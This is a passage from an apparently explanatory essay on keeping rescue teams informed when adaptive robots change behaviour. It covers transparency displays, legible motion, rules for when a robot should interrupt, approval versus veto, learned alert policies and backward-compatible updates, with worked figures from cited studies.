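The operator could instead decide when to see more. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this with 73 students in one experiment and 88 in another. On each of 150 simulated missions, students chose the better of two unmanned vehicles based on speed, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. A computer adviser recommended one and was right 80 percent of the time.

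The basic display showed how heavily the adviser weighted each factor. The detailed display also showed which vehicle the adviser rated better on each factor and how it calculated the scores, including the effects of conditions such as rain. A careful student could use this to catch the adviser's mistakes, such as failing to account for rain. Students had the basic display for a third of the missions, the detailed one for another third, and a choice between them for the rest.

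Participants chose the detailed display on 39 percent of missions in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second, although it didn't make them wait longer. They chose it more often when a mission looked difficult. In the first experiment, they rated missions' difficulty at 5.5 out of 10 on average when they wanted details and 3.9 when they didn't. Telling them that a mistake would cost them more of their bonus made no clear difference to how often they chose it.

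Students were no more accurate when they could choose a display than when they had either one all the time. In the first experiment, they accepted correct advice 88 percent of the time with the basic display, 92 percent with the detailed one and 91 percent when they could choose. With the detailed display or the choice, however, they were no better at rejecting wrong advice and leaned more towards agreeing with the adviser. If the adviser is right on 80 missions out of 100, going from 88 to 92 percent means about three more correct decisions, but students would catch no more of its 20 mistakes.

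Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled these results with those of their four earlier experiments on similar tasks. Overall, the detailed display made decisions faster and more accurate and reduced workload. The gain in accuracy still came from accepting good advice, and the bias towards agreeing remained. This is a concern for a team that relies on a veto, because a plausible reason such as "slipped on wet plaster dust" may make the operator less likely to stop a bad change, such as a switch to an unsafe route.

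The students in the experiments were novices who were still improving at the task, so trained operators might be better at judging when they need details. But training may not help an operator who hasn't noticed that a robot has changed. Students asked for more detail when they could see that a mission was hard. That operator will think the robot's next room is easy and have no reason to ask. It seems safer for the robot to announce every change that affects somebody's plans and give the detailed reasons only when the operator asks.

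### Motion as a display

The medic's hands are busy and the searcher may have no screen, but both can see a nearby robot, and its movement can show where it is going. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguishes predictable motion, which is what people expect when they already know the robot's goal, from legible motion, which lets people who don't know the goal work it out quickly.

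Suppose a robot approaches two neighbouring doorways and is heading for the left one. A straight path is predictable, but for the first few metres it looks much like a path to the right doorway. If the robot swings out to the left early, the path is longer but the goal is clearer. Dragan and Srinivasa model what the watcher infers with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

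The term on the left is how confident the watcher is in a goal after seeing part of the path. P(goal) is how likely the watcher thought that goal was beforehand. P(path so far | goal) is how likely the robot would be to move this way if it had that goal. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect robots to be efficient, so this probability falls exponentially as a path becomes less efficient, for example because it is longer than necessary. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the values are scaled so that the watcher's confidence in all the goals adds up to 100 percent.

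If both doorways seem equally likely at first, only the path matters. Say the straight path has a likelihood of 0.5 if the robot is going left and 0.4 if it is going right. The watcher's confidence in the left doorway is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 56 percent

With the exaggerated turn, the likelihoods might be 0.3 and 0.05:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05) = 86 percent

A robot going left is less likely to take the exaggerated turn than the straight path, because the turn is less efficient. The turn still signals that the robot is going left, because it would make far less sense for a robot going right.

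A planner can score a whole path by averaging the watcher's confidence in the true goal over time, giving more weight to the early part, according to *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025). Suppose confidence over four seconds is 50, 56, 70 and 95 percent on the straight path, and 70, 86, 95 and 99 percent on the exaggerated one. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the scores are 60 and 83 percent. Both paths are almost equally clear by the end, but the medic may step in front of the robot before then.

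*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) found that people worked more fluently with a robot when its motion was legible than when it was merely predictable. Motion planned only to get the job done could harm coordination. In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), moderately exaggerating the robot's motion made its goal clearer, but exaggerating it further confused people and made them less confident about what the robot intended. A rescuer who saw a robot swing several metres to the left might reasonably think its steering had failed.

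Motion also has to suit the person watching. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, by Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, points out that earlier methods assumed a watcher who could see everything the robot did. A swing to the left is obvious from behind the robot, but much less obvious to a medic watching from the side through a gap in a wall. In a collapsed building, the robot may also have no room to swing. People also have to be looking at the robot, and a medic treating a casualty is heavily distracted. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), an experiment in which people repeatedly met a robot head-on in a hallway, found that distraction changed the effects of legible motion.

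### When the watcher expects the old behaviour

A watcher's estimate of P(path so far | goal) depends on how they expect the robot to behave, so it may be wrong after the robot adapts during a mission. Suppose the left doorway is at the top of a ramp, and the level route to it starts out towards the right doorway. A robot that now avoids slopes sets off to the right even when its goal is the left doorway. A medic who expects the old behaviour might give this path a likelihood of 0.05 for the left doorway and 0.5 for the right one. If the medic initially thought both doorways were equally likely, they would now be 91 percent confident in the wrong one.

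The medic is worse off than someone who knows nothing about the robot and guesses 50 percent. The robot can't rely on legible motion to correct this unless its planner accounts for what the medic expects. Dragan and Srinivasa consider it a major unsolved problem to work out what each watcher expects, even for robots that don't change.

People can learn what to expect from a robot by watching it, but not quickly or completely. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa asked 25 people to learn how a robot arm reached for a bottle by watching 13 recordings. People picked out the robot's real movement from three options 62 percent of the time before watching and 77 percent afterwards. They were trying to learn, the task was narrow, and they had much more to learn from than a rescuer who has seen one detour. When the robot moved less naturally, some motions stayed hard to predict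 even after people had watched more than twice as many examples. Many people also became too trusting and moved closer to the robot than was safe.

A short message can help much sooner. The robot could announce its destination, which changes P(goal), or its new rule, which changes P(path so far | goal). Suppose hearing the destination makes the medic 95 percent sure of the left doorway before seeing the robot move. Suppose also that someone who knows the new rule gives the path a likelihood of 0.5 if the robot is heading for the left doorway and 0.4 if it is heading for the right.

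| What the medic has heard | Confidence in the correct doorway after seeing the path |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% |
| "Avoiding slopes" | 56% |
| "Going to left doorway" | 66% |
| Both | 96% |

Telling the medic the robot's destination helps slightly more than telling them the rule, and the medic doesn't have to work anything out from it. But the destination is only useful for one trip, and a medic who hears nothing else will still be surprised by the robot's path. The rule takes more thought, but it helps the medic each time the robot comes to a ramp.

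## When the robot should interrupt

A message about a robot's new route is useful to the medic, but it may arrive while the medic is trying to stop a casualty's bleeding. Reporting every change overloads people, and they start ignoring the reports. When robots report too little, people rely on an out-of-date idea of what the robots will do.

### Alerts that people ignore or miss

Alert fatigue means people respond less to alerts after receiving too many unnecessary ones. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, warns that people tend to ignore, mistrust or turn off alarms that are usually false.

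Even an accurate robot will send mostly unnecessary alerts if few of its changes are disruptive. Suppose one in a hundred of its changes disrupts somebody's work. The robot flags 95 percent of those, but also 5 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 changes, it flags 95 that matter and 495 that don't, so about five in every six alerts are unnecessary.

*Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which a computer interrupted people either in the middle of a task or at a natural break. Mid-task interruptions made people slower, more anxious and more likely to make errors.

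Unobtrusive messages cause less disruption, but people miss them. When an airliner's automation changes flight mode, a green box briefly highlights the change on the pilots' main display. Boeing's research indicates that pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of these changes (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). Displaying a notice therefore doesn't ensure that a robot's operator knows about a change.

### A rule for interrupting

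A simple rule weighs these problems against each other. The robot should interrupt when

chance that the person needs to know × cost of not knowing > cost of interrupting

The harm from interrupting and the harm from staying silent can both be measured in seconds of the team's time. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the medic needs to know about the robot's detour, and that not knowing would delay the team by 60 seconds, because the robot and the stretcher would meet in the corridor and one would have to back out. The expected delay from staying silent is 6 seconds. If an interruption takes 5 seconds, the robot should interrupt. If the chance were 8 percent, the expected delay would be 4.8 seconds and the robot should stay silent.

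*Towards Flexible Teamwork* applied almost the same rule to teams of software agents in 1997. Simulated helicopter pilots announced that they had passed a waypoint only when visibility was poor. In good visibility, their teammates probably knew already, and little depended on their knowing. The pilots reported enemy tanks even if their teammates had probably seen them, because the consequences of missing one were so serious.

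The chance in the rule is therefore the chance that the information matters to the medic and that the medic doesn't already have it. If there is a 40 percent chance that the medic will need the corridor while the robot is in it, and a 25 percent chance that the medic hasn't seen the robot coming, the combined chance is 10 percent.

In tests with four pilots, agents that always communicated sent at least ten times as many messages as agents that followed the rule, and both teams completed the mission. A third team, which communicated only when the stakes were high, got stuck on the way because nobody sent a message of medium importance that the others needed. The tests show that the rule can save many messages without spoiling coordination, but not how many messages people can tolerate, because software agents don't get tired of them.

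The robot may also be wrong about what it is going to do. An extended version of the rule includes this:

chance the robot is right × chance the person needs to know × cost of not knowing > cost of interrupting + chance the robot is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the robot is 90 percent sure that it will use the corridor, and a false alarm would make the medic spend 20 seconds moving the stretcher for nothing. The left side is now 5.4 seconds and the right side is 7, so the robot shouldn't announce that it is coming. It could instead say that it may use the corridor, which is less useful but also less likely to make the medic move the stretcher unnecessarily.

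The rule works badly for injuries, because the harm of an injury can't sensibly be measured in seconds. A team could instead have its robots interrupt whenever there is a real chance that somebody will get hurt.

The numbers are also rough. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* used only low, medium and high values. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) gives an exact version that considers every possible past and future state of the team instead of using a single number for each term. A rescue team couldn't supply the probabilities for that, but it could agree before the mission that blocking a stretcher is a serious problem and arriving ten seconds late is a minor one.

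### How tempo and workload change the answer

At a higher operational tempo, people are more likely to act before they find out about a change, and they have less time to recover from a mistake. Both are reasons to interrupt. But interrupting also does more harm when a person has other urgent things to do.

Workload similarly gives the robot reasons both for and against interrupting. A busy medic is more likely to have missed the robot's detour, but also loses more by stopping to listen. The table gives invented figures for four situations.

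| Situation | Chance of needing to know | Cost of not knowing | Expected loss | Cost of interrupting | Interrupt now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic checking a stable casualty | 10% | 60 seconds | 6 seconds | 5 seconds | Yes |
| Same task, slower tempo | 5% | 30 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 5 seconds | No |
| Medic about to carry the casualty out | 30% | 120 seconds | 36 seconds | 8 seconds | Yes |
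| Medic stopping heavy bleeding | 15% | 60 seconds | 9 seconds | 30 seconds | No |

The robot usually can't be certain what the person is doing. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, deal with this by averaging the loss from an interruption over everything the person might be doing. If there is a 70 percent chance that the operator is free and would lose 2 seconds, and a 30 percent chance that they are freeing another robot and would lose 12, the expected loss is 5 seconds.

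Horvitz and his colleagues also consider when the person would have found out anyway. Suppose the 6 seconds of expected loss build up evenly over two minutes. If the operator will look at the robot within 30 seconds, staying silent loses at most 1.5 seconds, so the robot shouldn't interrupt. But a busy operator looks at each robot less often, which makes a message more valuable when it is most disruptive. Their system handled email in an office, where a bad decision does much less harm than it would in a collapsed building.

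### Waiting for a better moment

The robot can hold a message until the person is free, but deliver it after a set time if they are still busy. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) calls this bounded deferral. It describes a study of 113 computer users, which found that medium-urgency emails could wait three minutes and low-urgency emails four.

A robot that will enter the medic's corridor in one minute can't wait that long. The limit has to leave time for the robot to speak and for the medic to understand and act. Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues (2025), in *Timing the Message*, estimate that each spoken word takes about 0.3 seconds, so "Clear east corridor, robot coming in one minute" takes 2.4 seconds. If the medic then needs a second to react and 15 seconds to move the stretcher, the robot can hold the message for about 40 seconds. After a delay, the message would have to give the time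 remaining instead of "one minute".

Hsu and colleagues trained a software assistant to account for such delays when choosing what to say and when. It succeeded over 40 percent more often than methods that ignored the delays, in simulations of tasks such as merging onto a motorway. But the people were simulated too, so their delays were assumed rather than measured.

Several minor messages can also share one interruption. If three changes each have an expected loss of 2 seconds, none justifies a 5-second interruption on its own. Their combined loss is 6 seconds, which justifies interrupting if hearing all three takes only slightly longer than hearing one. Horvitz and colleagues point out that adding the values can exaggerate the benefit if the messages are about the same thing.

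The robot can also interrupt less forcefully. Suppose an icon takes 1 second of the operator's time and a spoken message takes 5 seconds, but the operator misses 35 percent of icons and 5 percent of spoken messages. The table shows the benefit of each after subtracting the time the interruption takes.

| Expected loss if the operator doesn't know | Net benefit of an icon | Net benefit of speech |
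|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 38 seconds | 52 seconds |

The icon is better for the small loss and speech for the large one. *Help or Hindrance* (2025) found some support for combining visual signals with speech. In its experiment with teams under time pressure, workload fell when a robot used speech to help people find objects and lights to remind them of tasks.

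### Approval, veto, notice or log entry

The rule helps decide whether somebody should hear about a change now. Whether they should also have a say depends mainly on whether the robot can undo the change and whether anyone has time to object. The rescue team could sort its robots' changes like this:

| Change | Main consideration | How to involve people |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping to a lower floor from which it can't climb back | A mistake could lose the robot for the rest of the search | Approval |
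| Swapping rooms with another robot | Easy to reverse, but the leader may know a reason not to | Veto, with 30 seconds to object |
| Avoiding slopes over 15 degrees | Probably sensible, but it changes routes and arrival times | Notice |
| One small update to its predictions about the ground | Expected loss of a fraction of a second | Log entry |

People can look up a log entry later without being interrupted. A robot that logs many updates to its predictions should still check their combined effect. If each update has a 0.1 percent chance of delaying somebody by 60 seconds, the expected delay is 0.06 seconds per update, and a hundred updates add up to 6 seconds, the same as the detour. But updates may cancel out or reinforce one another, so the robot would do better to compare its current routes with those it would have chosen at the start than to add up the expected delays.

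The right category can change during the mission. Suppose the robot starts avoiding slopes while searching a level floor. This affects nobody, so a log entry is enough until the leader sends the robot to a room at the top of a ramp. The robot should therefore apply the rule again whenever plans change, not only when its own behaviour does.

Approval involves so much waiting that the team should reserve it for rare changes, but a veto is a poor substitute when a mistake is irreversible. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) also found that operators with only a veto performed best on several measures in the simulated strike mission, but their drones destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. The group was too small to show how often such mistakes happen, but the result shows that good average performance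 can hide very serious errors.

When the robot can't safely carry on as before while it waits for approval, it can make a small, cautious change immediately and leave the larger decision to a person. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) proposes this for autonomous ships, because people may need minutes to regain awareness and respond. After an alert, the ship carries out a single cautious manoeuvre, which the operator can override at any time. A rescue robot that slipped on a slab could similarly back off immediately, then ask whether to look for another route. The ship experiments involved one vessel, so they don't show whether one operator could handle several such alerts.

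The team might also want more approvals early on, before people know their robots. In *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023), 16 students each directed two simulated robots that could refuse orders, for example to deal with a gas leak that only the robots could detect. One version estimated the student's trust from the commands they sent. While trust was low, its robots gave their reason for going against an order and asked for confirmation. Teams with this version prevented the explosion in nearly every game, significantly more often than teams whose robots had a fixed level of autonomy, and the students sent fewer commands. But this version changed several things at once, so the confirmations may not have caused the improvement. It also seems risky for a robot to stop asking about irreversible changes just because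 people have come to trust it.

### A robot that learned when to ask for help

A robot could learn from past missions when a message is worth sending, because it is hard to specify the chances and consequences for every situation. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that decides when an exploring robot should alert its operator, who can respond by giving the robot a waypoint to drive to.

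The policy's inputs include the robot's recent speed, its change in position, the area it has explored, the time since its last alert, and local maps of how difficult the surrounding ground is to cross. Because the policy receives a sequence of these readings, it can distinguish a robot that has paused from one that has gradually stopped making progress.

A neural network uses these inputs to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much progress the robot will make by itself and how much a person's help would add. It learned to make the first estimate from periods when the robot explored alone, and the second from how much new area the robot covered after people stepped in.

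The two estimates don't directly trigger an alert. Learning to make them helps the network pick out useful patterns in its inputs. A separate part of the network estimates the total future reward from sending an alert and from carrying on, and the robot does whichever has the higher value. Jiang and colleagues defined the reward as follows:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The explored area grows during a time step | +1 |
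| It doesn't grow | −1 |
| The robot sends an alert, somebody helps, and the area grows | 1 + 10 / (1 + e^−growth) |
| The robot sends an alert, somebody helps, and the area doesn't grow | −1 |
| The robot sends an alert, nobody helps, and it makes progress anyway | −1 |
| The robot sends an alert, nobody helps, and it stays stuck | +1 |

With growth of 1, the reward for a successful alert is 8.3. The reward is about 6 even when growth is very slight, and it never exceeds 11. Neither the rewards nor the inputs include how busy the operator is. In terms of the interruption rule, the policy learns a lot about the benefit of an alert but very little about how much it disrupts the operator. The policy loses a point for an alert that achieves nothing, whether the operator was idle or doing something important.

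The policy learned offline, from recordings of 134 simulated missions rather than by trial and error on a working robot. A policy trained this way may overrate choices that are rare in the recordings, so Jiang and colleagues used a method that lowers the estimated value of those choices.

They then tested the policy with 20 people, mostly novices, who supervised a real four-legged robot exploring outdoors. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with alerts based on fixed thresholds, and one with learned alerts. The fixed system sent an alert when the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. Throughout each session, people also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected.

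| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and then progress | n/a | 47% | 63% |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The robot explored 14 percent more area with learned alerts than with fixed thresholds, although it interrupted people less. Workload was also significantly lower. The differences in trust could be due to chance, and people rated the two kinds of alert as about equally useful. The evidence is strong for the larger explored area but weaker for fewer alerts (p = 0.042) and a higher success rate (p = 0.048).

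These were all requests for help. A robot that takes a sensible detour doesn't need help, so under this policy it would have no reason to alert the medic or the leader. To learn which changes to announce, a robot would need records of what people did differently after hearing about a change. Those are harder to collect than records of explored area.

Jiang and colleagues didn't measure situation awareness directly either. Participants said that alerts reminded them to look at the robot and reduced the need to monitor it constantly. The alerts might have improved their awareness, or participants might have looked at the robot only after an alert and known less about what it did between alerts. The results for area and workload fit both explanations.

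The policy also stayed fixed during use. If it had kept learning, people might have become less sure what the robot's silence meant. With fixed thresholds, an operator can infer from silence that the robot has recently moved or explored something. A learned policy may stay silent because the robot is doing well or because it estimates that the operator couldn't help.

Even 10.7 alerts in ten minutes is a lot, because a single robot is then sending one every 56 seconds. Three such robots would send one every 19 seconds. If each alert took 10 seconds to handle, the operator would spend more than half their time on alerts. Jiang and colleagues leave teams of several robots to future work.

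### What requirements documents ask for

People who commission a robot can also require it to announce its changes, but few of the documents they might copy from include many requirements of this kind. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collected 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and research papers. Only 10 were about notifying people when a robot changes mode, compared with 35 about showing its status.

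They then collected another 448 requirements from 19 sources in six fields. Six were about mode changes, none of them from emergency response or aviation. (The field totals add up to 482 instead of 448, but the entries for mode changes do add up to six.) The second collection was not meant to be exhaustive, so these figures only suggest that emergency-response documents neglect the subject. A count is also a poor measure of importance, since one broad requirement can cover every mode change a robot makes.

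Mavridou and colleagues quote a fairly broad requirement from a NASA standard, under which a robot must notify its operator of mode changes in any safety-critical operation. But the rescue robot could comply and still surprise its team, because an update to a learned policy may not count as a mode change, and the medic isn't the operator. The requirement also doesn't specify how early the robot must give notice.

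The FAA's chapter comes closer to addressing timing. It recommends warning people of an expected failure early enough for them to adjust. It also recommends keeping people informed of what the automation is doing and not interrupting them at critical moments. These two recommendations can conflict when a robot changes its route while the medic is busy.

A requirement for the rescue robots could settle that conflict in advance. For example, a robot could be required to warn anybody in a corridor at least 20 seconds before entering it, even if they are busy, but to hold news of a late arrival for up to a minute if the leader is speaking on the radio. Testers could check both rules with a stopwatch.

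## Showing people how a learned behaviour has changed

A twenty-second warning that a robot is coming helps the medic once, but to plan the rest of the search, the medic also needs a rough idea of how the robot behaves. That idea goes out of date when the robot learns, so the team can do worse even though the robot has improved.

### How a better robot can make a team worse

People who work with a machine learn to rely on it where it succeeds and to step in where it fails. An update may reduce failures overall but cause new ones in cases that people have stopped checking. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The software is right 95 percent of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it with elderly patients.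 An update makes it right 98 percent of the time, but it now makes mistakes about elderly patients without the doctor knowing.

They measure this risk with a compatibility score:

compatibility score = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Suppose the rescue robot has to cross 100 floors. Its old policy succeeds on 80 of them and its new policy on 90, but the new policy succeeds on only 72 of the original 80. The score is 72 / 80 = 0.9. The new policy fails on the other eight floors, where people had learned to trust the robot. The table assumes that the operator knew the old policy perfectly and drove the robot by hand wherever it would have failed.

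| | Old policy | New policy, operator still expects the old one | New policy, operator has relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot crosses by itself | 80 | 72 | 90 |
| Operator drives it across | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Robot fails | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The robot has improved, but the team has gone from no failures to eight. The operator also wastes time driving the robot across 18 floors that it could now cross alone.

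Bansal and colleagues found that people can do worse with an AI adviser after an update makes it more accurate. In their experiment, online workers sorted objects with the adviser's help. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the right answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Halfway through 150 rounds, the adviser's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 percent. Workers did better than they would have without the update if it added no new errors, but worse if it did, because they had to learn again when to trust the adviser.

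How much outdated expectations reduce earnings depends on what a mistake costs. At those rates, the operator in the table would earn 320 cents with the old policy, 160 with the new policy and outdated expectations, and 360 after relearning. If a mistake cost only 4 cents, the operator with outdated expectations would earn 256 cents instead of 160.

The score counts only successes, so changes that matter to teammates can leave it unaffected. A robot that now reaches every room through the medic's corridor still succeeds everywhere and scores 1. People who plan around a robot would find it more useful to know the share of situations in which it still does what it used to do. Bansal and colleagues also define compatibility for a single user, counting only the cases in which that person trusts the system. By that definition, the same update could be compatible for the medic but not for the leader.

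### Training a robot to keep what people rely on

Ordinary training doesn't preserve old successes. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The later versions were all more accurate, but they kept only 40 to 76 percent of the earlier versions' correct answers. The remedy they propose is an extra penalty during training:

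training loss = usual loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

With λ set to 1, a mistake on one of those cases counts double. In their tests, compatibility could rise at first without much loss of accuracy, but raising it further made the new version less accurate.

Later work mostly refined this idea. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailored the penalty to each user, but the gains varied widely between users. *MUSCLE* (2024) found the same problem in language models. In some updates, more than 60 percent of the answers it compared got worse, and the problem was greater when the new model was only slightly better overall. Adding a component trained for compatibility reduced the new errors and kept most of the improvement. *FlipGuard* (2024) describes methods that keep the old model in use, for example to choose among the new model's candidate answers.

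As a simpler safeguard, the four-legged robot checks each update against older footsteps. This protects its average performance, but the average can stay the same while mistakes shift from one kind of floor to another.

It would help if a robot could at least warn people where an update had made it worse. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested whether the new model's confidence, or several measures of how far the two versions disagreed, could give such a warning in five updates to small language models. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, and measures of disagreement often added information on harder mathematics and programming, but no signal worked best throughout. Especially in programming, the new errors weren't just on questions the old model had found hard. A robot's terrain network is a different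 kind of system, but there is no obvious reason to expect its new mistakes to be easier to predict.

### Why expectations lag behind

Someone who has watched a robot cross fifty floors won't change their mind quickly, and in one sense they shouldn't. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, compare people with this rule for estimating how reliable a machine is:

new estimate = (S × old estimate + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

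S is the number of past observations that the old estimate is worth. Suppose an operator thinks the robot crosses 98 percent of floors safely, based on fifty floors, and then sees it fail twice. With S = 50, the estimate falls only to 94 percent, which is correct if the robot is the same as before. If it has just learned something, its old record should count for less, and setting S = 2 would bring the estimate down to 49 percent. Even a message saying only that the robot has changed is therefore useful, because people can then give less weight to its record.

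People often don't revise their estimates at all. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI help on language, travel and picture questions. After each of 7,200 answers, people learned whether the AI had been right and rated how likely it was to be right in future. The rating didn't change in 67 percent of cases. It was more likely to change when the result was more surprising, and when it did, it changed by nearly as much as the rule would predict. Some people may have changed their minds slightly without changing their rating, so the share of cases in which people learned nothing is probably lower than 67 percent.

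People who watch a robot closely might still misjudge what it has learned. In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) examined 20 papers on people teaching robots and concluded that people use a robot's visible behaviour to judge whether it has learned. A robot can therefore learn many small things before anyone notices, and in some experiments scripted gaze or movement persuaded people that a robot was learning when it wasn't.

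### Comparing the old behaviour with the new

The most direct way to bring people up to date is to show them the old and new behaviours. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested which situation to show. They analysed results from 280 people, who trained a software agent to collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, a person watched the agent, corrected moves they disagreed with and received an updated agent. The updated agent used whichever of a small set of pre-trained policies agreed best with the person's corrections. The researchers warned everyone that updates could make the agent worse.

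One group received only a notice that the agent had been updated, and the update took effect automatically. The other three groups saw the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups saw them on the grid where they had given the corrections, another on a random grid, and the third on the grid where the two agents' scores differed most.

People who saw the biggest difference were the best at choosing the agent that did better on average over 18 grids. The gap was largest when the update was harmful:

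| | Same grid | Grid with the biggest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates judged correctly, over all grids | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Helpful updates judged correctly, on the original grid | 89.8% | 77.7% |

People who watched a replay of the same situation did worse than chance at detecting harmful updates. They could see that the agent had fixed the mistake they corrected, but not what else had changed. Similarly, a rescue operator who watched the robot avoid the slab it had slipped on would be reassured, but wouldn't learn whether its behaviour on level floors had changed.

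The agents that people ended up with also differed in average score, with 9.77 in the biggest-difference group, 9.02 in the random group and 8.11 in the notice-only group. Part of the gap between the biggest-difference and notice-only groups must come from being able to reject an update, which the notice-only group couldn't do. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well people would have judged updates from a notice alone. They would often have been right to assume that an update was an improvement, since about 65 percent of that group's updates raised the average score.

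People were about equally satisfied with all three kinds of demonstration, so a team that asked its members which they preferred could easily choose the wrong one.

The method depends on knowing how well both agents would score on each grid, which the researchers could calculate but a robot in a collapsed building can't. The robot could instead look for situations in which its old and new routes differ most, although Solomon and colleagues didn't test exactly that. A single extreme example can also mislead. If an update gains 1 point on each of 17 grids and loses 5 on an 18th, it is better overall, but the most extreme example would show people only the loss.

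### Teaching people the policy itself

Comparing two behaviours shows people what changed in one situation. To predict what the robot will do in other situations, they have to work out the rule behind the examples, and teaching them to do that has proved difficult.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) borrows a technique from mathematics lessons, in which pupils explain and correct a wrong answer. Thirty-nine people learned how two simulated robots chose their routes, for example how far one would go to avoid mud. They all watched the same demonstrations, then practised in three groups. One group predicted the robot's route, another also explained its prediction, and a third first explained and corrected a wrong route. The wrong routes were based on common mistakes in an earlier study. Everyone took a test immediately afterwards, and 30 people took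 a second test one or two days later.

The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups that gave explanations improved slightly between the two tests while the other group got slightly worse, but these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59 for correct routes). Judging from the reported statistics, the teaching method accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in how much people's number of correct routes changed. With 8 to 12 people per group at the second test, this estimate is too uncertain to show whether the method works.

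People who explained the robot's routes in terms of trade-offs, such as mud against distance, tended to predict its behaviour better than those who copied the examples. However, very few people used other approaches, and those who reasoned about trade-offs may simply have been better at the task. The result still suggests telling the operator how the robot's trade-offs have changed, as well as showing a new route.

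Misunderstandings can also start while a person is teaching the robot. An operator who drives around the slab may mean "avoid slopes", while the robot learns "avoid dust". Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tried to detect this by asking people what they meant to teach. In their study, 150 people taught a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle by showing it groups of three tokens. Before each lesson they wrote down their intention in up to ten words. A language model matched this to the concepts the robot could learn, and the system calculated:

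mismatch = 1 − (learned concepts the person meant to teach / all learned concepts)

If a person wants to teach "large" but shows three small tokens, the mismatch is 1 because the robot learns "small". This formula leaves out concepts that the person meant to teach but the robot missed, although one of the paper's worked examples includes them.

| Feedback after each lesson | Average score, as a share of the maximum |
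|---|---|
| How well the lesson matched the person's intention | 80.9% |
| Only whether the robot had learned something | 73.4% |
| None | 68.3% |

The difference between the top two rows is about a third of a standard deviation, and it only just reached significance in a one-sided test. The difference between the top and bottom rows is more convincing, at a little over half a standard deviation. But people who received feedback on their intentions didn't feel they understood the robot any better. They rated the accuracy of their own mental model at 2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.2 and 2.3 in the other groups. The feedback seems to have helped them avoid bad lessons without teaching them how the robot learned. It would still be useful to the rescue operator, who could see the mistake at once if the robot replied "learned: avoid dust".

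### When nobody can watch a demonstration

None of these methods suits a fast search. If a side-by-side demonstration lasts 15 seconds and each of three robots changes every two minutes, watching every demonstration would take 38 percent of the operator's time, and the medic couldn't watch any. The study by Solomon and colleagues covered five updates to one agent, and participants typically took about 25 minutes to complete it with nothing else to do.

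The closest evidence on a faster task comes from *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025). Sixty people flew four-minute simulated reconnaissance missions with an autonomous aircraft. Beforehand, one group read a six-page description of the aircraft, another practised with it, and a third did neither. In interviews, people said it was most useful to know how the aircraft chose its targets and what it did better or worse than they did. Most found the exact formulas for its priorities too complex to use in flight.

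Readers adopted sophisticated strategies soonest but became too cautious to get high scores. People who had practised took more risks and experimented more, although they felt less sure how the aircraft worked. The aircraft followed fixed rules, so the experiment doesn't show how people cope when a teammate changes. It does suggest that a message about a change should describe a choice the robot will make, not a new value in its software. It also suggests that an operator who hears that a robot avoids dust may stop sending it into dusty rooms that it could search by another route.

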